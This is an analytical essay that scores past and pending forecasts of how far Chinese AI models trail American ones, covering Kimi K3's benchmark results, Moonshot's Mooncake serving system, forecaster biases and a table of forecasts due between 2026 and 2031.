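Gwern's pessimistic predictions about China held up on the second and third tests but failed the first. OpenAI had released a reasoning model before R1, but DeepSeek explained how to build one. Gwern also expected Chinese AI to remain "just 6 months behind", which was close to the average lag in the year to July 2026. Gwern's explanation for the lag was less accurate than the estimate itself, since DeepSeek and Moonshot did assemble enough chips to train impressive models.

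### Two predictions that Kimi K3 seemed to refute

On 9 July 2026, SemiAnalysis claimed in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to reach the frontier. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 seven days later, and McNulty (2026) wrote in *Scarcity Is a Systems Architect* that the claim had "aged badly in record time".

Kimi K3 did not refute the claim if "the frontier" means the general level of the best two companies. Kan and colleagues evidently meant this, since they called frontier AI a "two horse race" between OpenAI and Anthropic and said that Google had fallen behind. Kimi K3 scored below both companies' best models and was 4.9 months behind on Epoch AI's scale, and the American lead has since grown. Moonshot did reach the frontier in front-end coding, which would refute the claim if leading in one kind of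 task were enough.

The claim's explanation is weaker than the claim itself. Kan and colleagues say that Google had also dropped out of the race, despite its enormous computing power. They add that Meta's Muse Spark did worse on most benchmarks than DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, although Meta has far more chips than either company. Computing power is therefore not sufficient to reach the frontier, and Kimi K3 doesn't settle whether it is necessary. The claim also has no deadline, so it can never be confirmed, though a Chinese model could refute it at any time.

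The other prediction, which is easier to score, is one Gordon attributes to unnamed analysts, who had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Gordon treated Kimi K3 as such a model, arriving months early, but the article appeared the day Kimi K3 was announced and relied on Moonshot's own tests. Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 at 157.3, below Fable 5's 160.

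On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the analysts were too cautious. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, on the same version of the tests. For the everyday work that the index measures, a Chinese model comparable to Fable arrived about three months earlier than the analysts predicted.

### Why forecasters were wrong in both directions

Forecasters overestimated China in 2017 and 2018 and underestimated it in 2023, and some overestimated it again in July 2026. Each time, they seem to have given too much weight to recent news. Toner, Xiao and Ding underestimated China in 2023, soon after Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot with only prerecorded examples. After Kimi K3 was released, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* put China's lag at "zero months, zero weeks, and zero days", down from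 six to nine months.

Exaggerating China's earlier lag can make a new release look even more dramatic. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as having gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind. Epoch AI's series, which starts in 2023, never shows a lag of more than 14 months.

Forecasters have also treated shortages as fixed limits, when engineers can often get around part of them. McNulty explains how Moonshot did this with Mooncake, its system for running models. Reading a user's request takes a lot of calculation, while writing the answer mainly requires fast access to memory. Mooncake runs the two jobs on separate groups of machines, so that chips suited to one don't sit half idle during the other. It also uses spare memory to store the results of reading a text, and reuses them when the same text comes up again. It rejects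 requests that it predicts it can't answer in time, before wasting any computing power on them.

These methods stretch Moonshot's supply of chips but don't end the shortage. McNulty thinks the shortage now limits how many people Moonshot can serve rather than what it can train, and the company's halt to new subscriptions supports this view. Predicting that Chinese developers would serve few customers would have been more accurate than predicting that they couldn't build a strong model.

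Many forecasters took a large supply of one input as a sign of success. Lee pointed to data and Aschenbrenner to electricity. In 2021, *Forbes* praised the Chinese model WuDao 2.0 for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Toner, Xiao and Ding point out that WuDao combined several models, which inflated the count. In the China Leadership Monitor, Ding similarly criticises a report by Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison for emphasising China's growing strength in AI research and development. He thinks such a focus on innovation makes China's challenge look greater than it is.

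### Do groups of forecasters do better?

Before Epoch AI had fully scored Kimi K3, scaling01 collected several estimates of the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates provide a small test of prediction accuracy.

| Estimate from July | Predicted score | Distance from Epoch AI's September score (157.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Teortaxes, another online commentator | 157–158 | 0 |
| scaling01's own guess | 156–157 | 0.3 |
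| scaling01's community | 158–159 | 0.7 |
| Formula based on the Artificial Analysis score | 158.3 | 1.0 |
| Calculation from the first test results | 155.5 | 1.8 |

The two individuals' forecasts were closer than the group's forecast and both calculations. However, every estimate falls within Epoch AI's margin of error, so the test can't show who forecasts best. The informed observers agreed closely, and even the largest miss equals only about a month and a half of progress at the frontier.

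David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, estimated that China was "maybe" three to six months behind (Council on Foreign Relations' *China, the United States, and the AI Race*). Of the ten Chinese models that set national records between July 2025 and July 2026, five were within that range at release and the other five were further behind. His estimate was slightly too short, but much closer than the estimate of "years, not months."

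The closest thing to an expert survey of the future gap comes from a summit at Tsinghua University in early 2026. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, speakers there agreed with Justin Lin that the chance of overtaking OpenAI was low, and one suggested that even 20 percent might be "highly optimistic". The outcome will be weak evidence about their judgement, because an event with a 20 percent chance still happens one time in five.

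### Forecasts still open

| Due | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2026 | Moonshot reaches Claude Mythos Preview's ECI score | scaling01 |
| 31 December 2026 | Z.ai reaches the same score | scaling01 |
| End of 2026 | Chinese organisations widely use a model with Mythos Preview's abilities | Institute for Progress |
| February 2027 | Moonshot overtakes Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 |
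| 7 March 2027 | China's overall trend reaches Mythos Preview's ECI score | scaling01 |
| July 2027 | The "AI bubble" in the United States has a correction | Alvin Graylin, in DW |
| Late 2027 | Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 |
| End of 2028 | Huawei's output is still about 1 percent of Nvidia's, if it uses only Chinese-made memory | Epoch AI |
| 2029 to 2031 | A Chinese company has overtaken OpenAI (under 20 percent likely) | eWeek |
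| 2030 | Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's by three to four years | Epoch AI |
| 2030 | China is the world's primary centre of AI innovation | DigiChina |

The projected date for matching Mythos Preview depends on which trend scaling01 extends. Moonshot's trend is steeper than China's, so it gives an earlier date, 23 December 2026. That is just outside the 90 percent range for the Chinese trend, which runs from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. December also looks unlikely because November's restrictions on chips and distillation may delay the next large models from Moonshot and Z.ai.

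Mythos Preview's score of 161 is an estimate, which scaling01 converted from Anthropic's version of the index and gave a range of 158 to 166. People could therefore disagree about whether a Chinese model that scores 159 has caught up. The simplest rule is to wait for the first Chinese model that Epoch AI scores at 161 or more.

Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index since scaling01 drew the trend lines in July, which complicates the forecasts for that index. On the new version, Moonshot's best model was 19 points behind Anthropic's in early December, so Moonshot would need an extraordinary release to take the lead by February.

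Anthropic's policy paper from May describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead and one in which China is neck and neck. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding questions the assumption that transformative AI will arrive within two years. The scenarios are also hard to score because people already disagree about whether a six-month gap is a commanding lead or a close race.
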